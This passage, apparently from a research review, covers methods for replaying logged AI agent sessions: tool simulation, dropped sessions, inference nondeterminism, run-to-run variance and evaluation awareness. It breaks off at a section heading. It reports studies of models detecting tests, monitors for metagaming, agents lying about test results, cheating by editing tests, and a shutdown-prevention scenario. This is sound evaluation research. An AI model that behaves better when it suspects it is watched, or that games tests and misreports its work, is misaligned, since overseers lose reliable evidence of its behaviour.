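| A database of tool results from other conversations | Examples of what a tool's results normally look like | The examples come from other cases, so the details may not fit |
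| Read-only access to network services | Evidence of what a network call would have returned | The services may have changed since the session |

The original trajectory also helps the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was down during the logged run. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a replay in which every tool works could make an agent look better than it is.

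The simulator could run most of the 600 tests on the March code and return real results. For the tests that need the shared database, it would have to predict the results from past examples. A predicted result such as "All database tests passed" would look normal even if it were false.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 discriminator the opening of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one with simulated tools. The discriminator had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

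A discriminator that can't tell the difference will guess, choosing the simulation about half the time, so 50% is parity. But it is parity only for this discriminator, whose instructions the researchers had refined over eight rounds while also improving the simulator. An engineer who works on the repository might notice at once that the output mentions a test that doesn't exist. The discriminator could also have averaged 50% by easily spotting half the simulations and mistaking the other half for the real thing.

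The test also measures whether a result looks real, which is different from whether it is correct. "598 passed, 2 failed" looks as real as "600 passed", but only one of them would make the agent's claim of success true. In the simulator's favour, the real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. The discriminator could have used differences between the models as a clue, and it still did no better than chance. (Whether the replayed model itself can notice the simulation is a separate question.)

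Replaying sessions with the same model that produced them gives better evidence for rating behaviour. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with simulated tools, the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in real internal use. This is encouraging because the replay environment caused most of the largest errors in their chat forecasts. However, the overall rates could be similar even if individual sessions were wrong, because errors can cancel out across sessions.

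Long sessions are harder to simulate because the simulator has to keep track of what the agent has changed. If the agent deletes a file at step 5, a folder listing at step 50 should not include it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) removes this difficulty by giving a language model the correct state and asking it to predict the result of one tool call. A program then checks the prediction. A model could do well on this benchmark and still lose track of changes over fifty steps.

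A simulator can also fail because it lacks a fact about the real system, such as a user's ID. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tests simulated versions of personal apps, avoids this by inferring the earlier state from each real session and loading it into the simulator. The loaded state includes the users and records the logged agent dealt with, but not a customer whom only the new agent looks up.

Simulated results can affect the observers too. In *Gecko* (2026), a language-model judge recognised 96.7% of successful tasks when the agent had used real tools, but 91.3% when it had used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures either way. So if a researcher replayed support sessions with real tools and coding sessions with a simulator, the coding agent could look up to about five percentage points less successful even if both agents did equally well. The researcher should therefore use the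 same kind of tools in both contexts where possible, and record which results were simulated.

### Sessions that drop out

Some sessions will fail whichever method the researcher chooses. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. They removed tasks whose container image (the saved environment from which a container starts) would not load, which left 39. The benchmark supplies an environment for every task, so a researcher who must reconstruct environments from logs could easily lose more.

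They had balanced the 100 tasks across 11 projects, but the 39 may not have the same balance, since one technical problem can remove many tasks from the same project. For ToolSandbox, a second benchmark, they used only the 509 scenarios that run entirely on local systems, because live services go down, change their formats and limit requests. Those are good reasons to exclude live services, but the exclusion means that the results describe agents whose tools behave predictably.

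*Trace2Eval* has a similar gap. Its admission rules exclude tasks that need private files, services with a login, or a company's internal platforms when nobody can reproduce them. Before this screening, the 300 candidate tasks closely matched real coding traffic in their mix of task types, technical fields and user roles. Even if the final 129 tasks still matched on all three, they would include too few sessions that depend on live systems.

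This can bias a comparison of contexts. Go back to the made-up support and coding products, and suppose that both are agents. The researcher can rebuild 90% of the support sessions but only 60% of the coding sessions, because more of the coding work depends on live systems. Suppose also that the agents are less candid in the sessions that depend on live systems, perhaps because more goes wrong there:

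| | Support | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions the researcher can rebuild | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Sessions that depend on live systems | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| All sessions | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The replay would show a gap of 0.6 points, when the true gap is 1.5. Losing sessions can also affect comparisons between observers. If B disagrees with the others mainly about sessions in which the agent blames a failing server, and those sessions drop out, B will appear to agree with them in the replay.

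Weighting can't replace the missing sessions, and without assumptions about them the researcher can only estimate the average within a wide range. If the missing 40% of coding sessions could score anywhere from 0 to 10, the coding average could be anywhere from 3.9 to 7.9.

The researcher can ask observers to re-rate the logged versions of both the sessions that stayed in the replay and the sessions that dropped out. If the dropped coding sessions score much lower, the replay is probably making the coding product look too good. This comparison shows whether the dropped sessions were unusual, but not how a new model would have handled them.

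The point at which a session drops out also matters. If a container won't load, the session fails before the agent has done anything, so the loss doesn't depend on the model. But some sessions stop because the agent made an unexpected call. If the researcher counts both as technical failures, a model that explores more will lose more of its sessions, and the remaining ones will make it look more like the old model than it is.

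### Letting observers inspect the final state

If a log doesn't show whether an agent did what it said, the researcher can repeat the logged actions without running the model again and let observers examine the resulting files or database. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *AJ-Bench* to test automated judges. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. For tasks with files, databases and office documents, they repeated the logged actions in order and then gave the judge tools to inspect the outcome.

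GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether each task had succeeded, with and without tools. The measure was F1, which falls when a judge accepts failures or rejects successes. Tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Not all of this improvement comes from rebuilt states, because about a third of the trajectories are web searches, which the judges checked on the live web.

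The benefit of tools varied a lot between tasks. For GPT-5 mini, they raised the score on presentation slides from 45.1 to 76.3, but on databases only from 65.5 to 67.3. Perhaps the log of a database task already contains most of the evidence, while a list of mouse clicks shows little about how a slide looks.

In the returns-page example, observers could open the final folder from March and run the 14 tests. If the tests failed, they would know that the agent's report was false, even if the log suggested otherwise. This depends on an accurate starting state and on actions that have the same effect every time. AJ-Bench includes only those office tasks that ended in the same state when the researchers repeated them, so its office tasks are selected in the same way as the replays above.

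Each observer also needs a separate copy of the final state. If two observers share a database and the first runs tests that empty a table, the second will find the table empty.

Even with identical copies, observers may look at different things. A may read the agent's summary and one file, while B runs every test. They could then disagree because one checked more thoroughly than the other. In AJ-Bench, the judges did better when allowed more steps. The researcher can record what every observer opened, or run a fixed set of checks once and give everyone the results. A fixed set keeps the evidence identical, but it leaves out anything that only a programmer like B would have thought to check.

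## Randomness in regenerated responses

Even with the right files and tools, a model that receives the same prefix twice will usually write two different responses. Three things can cause this:

| Source of variation | What changes | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software chooses words partly at random, on purpose | Fix the random seed, or set the temperature to zero |
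| Serving numerics | Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on how busy the server is | Use software that makes the arithmetic independent of load |
| Provider changes | The company running the model alters it, its settings or the software around it | Record versions, mix the order of the items, and repeat some control prompts |

### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If *z* is a token's score, then

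probability of a token = exp(*z* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*z* ÷ *T*) over all tokens

Suppose a customer asks whether a refund has gone through. At temperature 1, the model has a 70% chance of starting its answer with "Yes" and a 30% chance of starting with "Probably". The chance of "Yes" is 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer always starts with "Yes". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the first word can determine whether the rest of the answer sounds certain.

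The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed and the probabilities are both the same, the response will be the same too.

Setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness can change the system under study. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. With one agent framework, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero made no significant difference. If customers use an agent at temperature 1, observers of a replay at temperature zero may be rating a much worse agent.

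### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, uses this example and traces most of the variation at temperature zero to server load.

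A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so the arithmetic for one user's request can depend on how many other people are using the service. This changes the tokens' scores only slightly, but if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order. The rest of the response then continues from a different token.

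Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The company then ran the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

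Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small model running one sequence at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. Running each sequence alone a second time changed none. Training a model to separate its top two candidates cut the share of responses that changed from 53.8% to 38.1%. But this training lowers accuracy somewhat and produces a different model, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to study the deployed one.

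A seed doesn't remove this noise at higher temperatures either. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that the noise shifts token probabilities most when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. In the refund example, suppose the sampler picks "Yes" whenever its random number is below the probability of "Yes", and the seed produces 0.7005. The answer starts with "Probably" if that probability is 0.700, but with "Yes" if the noise raises it to 0.701.

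### Cheaper ways to get identical output

SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, soon adopted batch-invariant kernels, as LMSYS describes in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). These kernels could make serving much slower. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a whole batch of 11 requests ran 56% slower when one of them needed deterministic output.

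One way to make regenerated responses deterministic is to generate text at full speed, then recompute it in blocks of a fixed shape and go back wherever a token doesn't match. Only requests that need deterministic output go through this check, so the method suits a company replaying a few logs on servers that customers also use. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, which works better when every request must be deterministic, as in a large replay on dedicated servers.

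The latest method, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is faster still. It keeps the fast kernels but stops the software from switching between them as the batch changes. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. It also reproduced all 512 seeded responses in a set generated at temperature 1.

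Xin and colleagues also measured the effect of server load with the ordinary software, running 1,319 maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of load. For one model, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For another, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. The first model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so load changed its responses with little effect on their accuracy. Observers who check only the final answer would hardly notice the changes, but those who rate how candidly the model explains itself would read different explanations for more than half of the first model's problems.

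All these methods require control of the servers, and they reproduce the output exactly only with the same model on the same set-up. Xin and colleagues got different text from their own system when they tuned it for a different load.

### Changes by the provider

A researcher who uses a model through a company's API can't control the kernels and may not know when something has changed. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a partial remedy. The user sets a seed, and each response comes with a "system fingerprint" that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses, especially long ones, can still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match.

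According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a provider can update the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address users send requests to. The model's name can also stay the same, so a log that records only the name doesn't establish that a replay used the same system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) calls such changes drift within a single nominal model, and distinguishes them from a provider secretly substituting a different model.

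Anthropic made a change of this kind when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. This was the first of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), none of the three affected the API or the model's weights. A researcher who replayed the inputs behind the complaints through the API, with the old settings, would therefore have found nothing wrong.

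If researchers regenerate all the support chats on Monday and all the coding sessions on Thursday, the two contexts may differ because the product changed in between, just as logs from different months can. Regenerating the items in random order spreads any such change across both contexts.

The researcher can also send a small set of control prompts at the start, middle and end of the replay. Sampling will change the text each time, so the researcher has to compare several responses per prompt at each point. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model behind an API has changed, and examines how to run it with few tokens.

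### Two perfect observers who disagree

Suppose the support product has a fault, such as inventing a refund date, that appears in 20% of its responses. Two observers each regenerate a response to the same prompt, and each reports the fault if and only if it is present in their response.

They disagree when one response has the fault and the other doesn't. The chance that A's has it and B's doesn't is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree in

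2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of cases. They agree in the other 68%, but two people who each reported a fault at random 20% of the time would also agree in 68% of cases. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would therefore be zero for two observers who never make a mistake.

This assumes that the fault is equally likely on every prompt. If some prompts cause it more than others, the observers disagree less, even though the average is the same:

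| How the fault is spread | Average rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 20% chance | 20% | 32% |
| 40% of prompts have a 50% chance, the rest none | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of prompts always cause it, the rest never | 20% | 0% |

Real tasks seem to fall between these extremes. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of the runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. If every task had been equally hard, two perfect observers who each saw a different run of each task would have disagreed on 31% of the tasks. Results within tasks varied only about a third as much as that assumption implies, so the observers would have disagreed on about 11%.

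Even 11% is a lot when the observers have made no errors. The researcher can remove it by generating each response once, storing it, and showing every observer the same copy, as in re-rating.

### Small differences in long agent runs

A replayed agent can depart from the log at any step, so longer sessions are less likely to be reproduced. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 2% chance of departing, for instance by opening a different file. The chance that it follows the log for all 50 steps of a session is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of runs depart somewhere. The share that depart is 18% for a 10-step session and 98% for a 200-step session. If two observers each re-execute the 50-step session, both runs follow the log only 13% of the time. After the first departure, the log may no longer contain the tool results the agent needs.

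The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, and it counts only differences in the agent's actions. The wording differs much sooner. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, half of the pairs they compared had diverged by about the fifth token at temperature 1 and by about the 56th at temperature 0.

Most such differences are harmless, but some change whether the agent succeeds. In one task, an agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

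### How much agent runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation over 60,000 runs. They ran every combination of three models, two agent frameworks and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce it.

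Averages over 500 tasks hide most of the variation between runs of a single task. With one of the frameworks, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so the outcome depended on the run for about 37% of tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

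Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents the single task of improving a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million unseen flights. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two pairings with three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

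Variation between runs depends heavily on the test. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same agents four or five times on several benchmarks, and the standard deviation of the score ranged from 4.5 on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of one agent on operations-research problems had a standard deviation of at most 6.5 points. These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs. A researcher planning a replay should therefore run a pilot on their own tasks.

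The pilot's standard deviation gives the number of runs needed to compare two agents. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

runs per agent = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, which matches Bjarnason and colleagues' table. Each run covers all 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who used a single task, estimate that detecting the differences they saw between agents would take 39 to 113 runs per agent.

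### One response or several

Observers who all rate the same stored response are still rating only one of the responses the system might have written. This is true even if the software is deterministic. With batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got the same biography of Feynman 1,000 times, but a customer of an ordinary service might have received any of 80 versions. If the researcher wants to know how the system tends to behave, each prompt needs several responses, all of them stored and shown to every observer. On a deterministic server at a temperature above zero, each of those responses also needs a different seed, because the same seed would produce the same response.

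With a fault that appears 20% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once depends on the number of responses:

| Responses per prompt | Chance that at least one has the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

If a user reports that the AI invented a refund date and the researcher regenerates the response once, the new response probably won't contain the fault, and the user will seem to have been wrong. Even ten responses without the fault don't rule out the complaint, because they are consistent with a fault rate of up to about 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

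Complaints make this worse because users tend to report only the responses that have a fault. Suppose the fault appears in 20% of responses to a given input. All of the reported responses will have it, but only about 20% of the regenerated ones will, so the product will seem to have improved when nothing has changed. To check for an improvement, researchers should compare regenerated responses from both versions of the product, or randomly sampled logs from both.

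Observing rare misbehaviour takes many more runs. Ten of the 312 runs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's six pairings broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. At that rate, three runs have a 9% chance of including a violation, and a 95% chance takes 92 runs. An observer who checked only the scores would have rated those seven violations above every run that followed the rules.

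A researcher who wants to know how often the fault occurs across all support chats will get a more precise estimate from 300 prompts with one response each than from 100 prompts with three each, because prompts also differ in how often they produce the fault. Some prompts still need repeated responses to show whether they produce the fault often or did so by chance.

The researcher also has to keep whatever response comes out. Someone who regenerates a response because the first one looked odd, or picks the best of three, is showing observers a better system than customers get. If the product itself makes several attempts and delivers the best one, the researcher should store the response it would have delivered.

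## Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

If a model recognises a replay and behaves better because of it, the ratings shift in the same direction every time, so the error doesn't average out over many responses the way random variation does. A model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

### Detecting, remarking and acting

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, raise the possibility unprompted (usually in its private reasoning), or behave differently because of it. Each of these can happen without the others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When asked after the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and the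 older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting only unprompted mentions would have suggested that awareness was falling.

It also matters what the model is telling apart:

| What the model distinguishes | A typical clue |
|---|---|
| A benchmark from real use | An exam-style question |
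| A replay from real use | The conversation contains tool calls, but the model now has no tools |
| Inserted assistant turns from its own | The earlier replies are in another model's style |

The ability to spot inserted turns is called prefill awareness. Replays avoid most of the clues in the first row because their prompts come from real users, but they can still contain the other two kinds of clue. A model that spots every benchmark may therefore miss every replay, but a model can also detect a replay from these other clues when its prompts are perfectly natural.

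### GPT-5.2 on real, replayed and test conversations

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's conversations in production, in replays of its own logs, and in traditional evaluations. A separate GPT-5.2 call read each finished conversation and classified it as production traffic or an evaluation. Two monitors also checked the model's reasoning, one for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation and the other for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

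| | Production | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.84–29% |

The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for evaluations came largely from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

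In the capability tests, detection rates and rates of remarks can differ widely. On SWE-Bench, the classifier identified all of the roughly 3,000 runs as evaluations, but the model's reasoning contained no mention of an alignment evaluation.

The replay scored slightly lower than production on all three measures. With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, even these small gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, so the two sets differed in some way. The difference is in the harmless direction, since the replayed conversations seemed a little less like tests than the real ones.

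For chat, this is probably the best evidence that replays avoid evaluation awareness, but it has limits. The classifier had to choose between "production" and "evaluation", and nobody told it about replays, so it could reasonably call a real customer's question "production" even if the new response contained an odd tool error. A side-by-side comparison of the real and replayed versions, as in the discriminator test of simulated tools, would have been harder for the replays to pass.

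The sample also left out the settings where a replay is most likely to lack files or tools, such as Codex.

Finally, GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier assistant turns itself, so none of the prefixes were off-policy. For off-policy prefixes, Williams and colleagues report only how often the model mentioned being evaluated. GPT-5.4 did so 2.7 times per 100,000 responses when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 times in its own production traffic. The similar rates suggest that off-policy prefixes do little to make the model mention evaluation, but a model can recognise that it is being evaluated without mentioning it.

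### What similar averages can hide

Suppose 95% of a company's traffic is support chats and 5% is coding sessions. In real use, the model mistakes 5% of each for tests. In the replay, it still mistakes 5% of the support chats for tests, but 25% of the coding sessions, because some of their files are missing. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, so someone who checked only that rate could miss the fivefold increase for coding sessions.

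Opposite changes in individual conversations can cancel out in the average too.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably identify the affected items. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. It used a linear probe, which measures whether that activity looks more like the model's response to "You are talking to an AI evaluator" or to "You are talking to a real user". At each model's best layer, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet a judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the prompt-by-prompt correlation between the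 probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19.

The probe may be picking up some other difference between chats and benchmark questions, so this doesn't prove that the models silently recognised the tests. To know when a model had recognised an evaluation, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it did so, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity with three kinds of interpretability methods, including ten linear probes. None of the methods consistently did better than chance.

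The two results are compatible, because separating benchmarks from chats is easier than finding out which prompts a particular model recognised as tests. For now, a researcher can't reliably pick out the items in a replay that the model silently took for tests.

### Traces of the model that wrote the earlier turns

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge whether each was an evaluation. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a small calibration set, because questions that work for one model can fail for another. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family.

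Models can interpret the same clue differently. One task was to make a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and the prompt included a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading as a sign that the task was a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Asking can also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how the transcripts rank, but the question might raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

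Li and colleagues also found that which model had written a real conversation affected how test-like it seemed, and they checked whether regeneration removes this effect. They took conversations written by six models, deleted the last few messages and had the judging model write them again. Then they measured how much of the variance in test-likeness still depended on the original model:

| Messages regenerated | Variance explained by the original model |
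|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 9 | 9.9% |

Regenerating more messages made no clear difference. Nine messages may be only a small part of a long agent session, and everything before them is still in the original model's style.

A second experiment compared the effects of writing style and users' requests. Li and colleagues kept only the opening user message and the original model's first response, and had other models judge how test-like the pair seemed. They then replaced that response with one written by the judging model. The share of variance linked to the original model fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so most of the effect came from how the response was written.

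Of the six groups of conversations, Claude Opus 4.5's seemed the least test-like when its own responses were present, but its users' tasks seemed the most test-like once those responses were replaced. The style of its responses had obscured this difference between its users' tasks and those in the other groups.

This may seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that replayed and real conversations look alike, but the two studies asked different questions:

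| | Williams and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the earlier assistant turns | GPT-5.2 in every conversation | Six different models |
| What they compared | Real conversations with replayed ones | Conversations that different models had started |
| What they asked | Does replaying make a conversation seem more like a test? | Does replaying remove the influence of the original model? |
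| What they found | On average, it does not | It does not |

Both can be true. OpenAI's comparison had only one original model, so it could not have shown whether the choice of original model matters. All the conversations in the *EvalDetectBench* experiment began as real use, and the figures describe how strongly models wrongly suspected them of being tests, which doesn't show that the models recognised the replays.

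The effect matters when the contexts have used different models. Suppose the support product ran on a Claude model and the coding product on a GPT model, and a researcher replays both sets of logs through one new model. The coding sessions may seem more like tests to the new model only because of which model wrote the earlier turns. The new model might then behave differently in the two replays even if it would behave identically in real use of both products.

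### Recognising inserted turns

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when text they didn't write is presented as their own. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to choose the opposite answer, and asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output.

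Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged a genuine conversation. The rate was lowest for a complete earlier turn, which is the closest case to a replay. With stronger prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, so the rates without it probably understate the model's ability to detect insertions.

After a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 also returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion in 28% of cases. It may have recognised the turn silently, or it may have simply repeated its usual answer. Style mainly affected whether models reported an insertion. A match between the inserted choice and a model's own preference mainly affected whether the model went along with that choice.

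These questions exaggerate one clue, because an old model's reply in a real log seldom contradicts something the new model consistently prefers. In another experiment, closer to a replay, Wang and colleagues took public multi-turn conversations, replaced an assistant turn with text from another source, and had 14 models judge whether the turn was original. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

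Detection depended heavily on the type of conversation, which is the most worrying result for comparing contexts. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding sessions from other models', but close to chance on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In a replay of support chats and coding sessions, one model could therefore detect the replay more easily in the coding sessions and another in the chats.

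Some of this apparent self-recognition came from accidents. The software that reloaded the saved conversations had put tags, visible only in the raw request to the model, into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason to think the messages were not its own, and removing the tags changed how often it said so.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every coding session, including most of its own successful ones. A researcher therefore learns very little from a model's denial that it wrote a replayed turn without knowing how often the model denies writing its own turns.

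Misbehaviour in the log may be an especially strong clue that a session is a replay. When the earlier turns described seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. There were no genuine examples for comparison, so some of these denials may be a refusal to be associated with the actions. Either way, if a new model has to continue a session in which the old coding agent lied about its tests, it may react to the lie as something it didn't do. Its response then shows little about whether it would have lied itself.

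### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

UK AISI has come closest to testing whether agents can detect re-execution. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise tasks from logs of the institute's own use of Claude Code. They then ran those tasks again, with another model playing the user and supplying the tool results. When models had to say which of two sessions came from an evaluation, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance.

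The same set-up was much easier to recognise when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from suspicion caused by the task. The second kind does less harm in a replay, because the task would have caused it in real use too.

Anthropic has tried to make test environments more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a situation to test another. They gave the first model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from. A judge then compared each test with a real Claude Code session and chose the more realistic one. The judge chose the test in 4.6% of comparisons without the real materials and 32.8% with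 them. A rate of 50% would mean the tests seemed as realistic as the real sessions.

In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing the code's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Making the trials more realistic did not significantly change how often it cheated by editing the tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but that estimate was very uncertain. This is some evidence that a moderately unrealistic replay can still produce realistic behaviour. However, there were only 50 trials per condition, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested or in real use.

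Real materials help less when the task is strange. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, adding the real materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

Some real conversations look like tests too. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it judged harmful requests the least realistic and ordinary Claude Code sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write new responses to the opening messages of real harmful chats, and about 1% of the responses mentioned being evaluated.

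A context with many strange or harmful requests will arouse more suspicion than one with few, both in real use and in a replay, so only suspicion that the replay adds will distort the comparison.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

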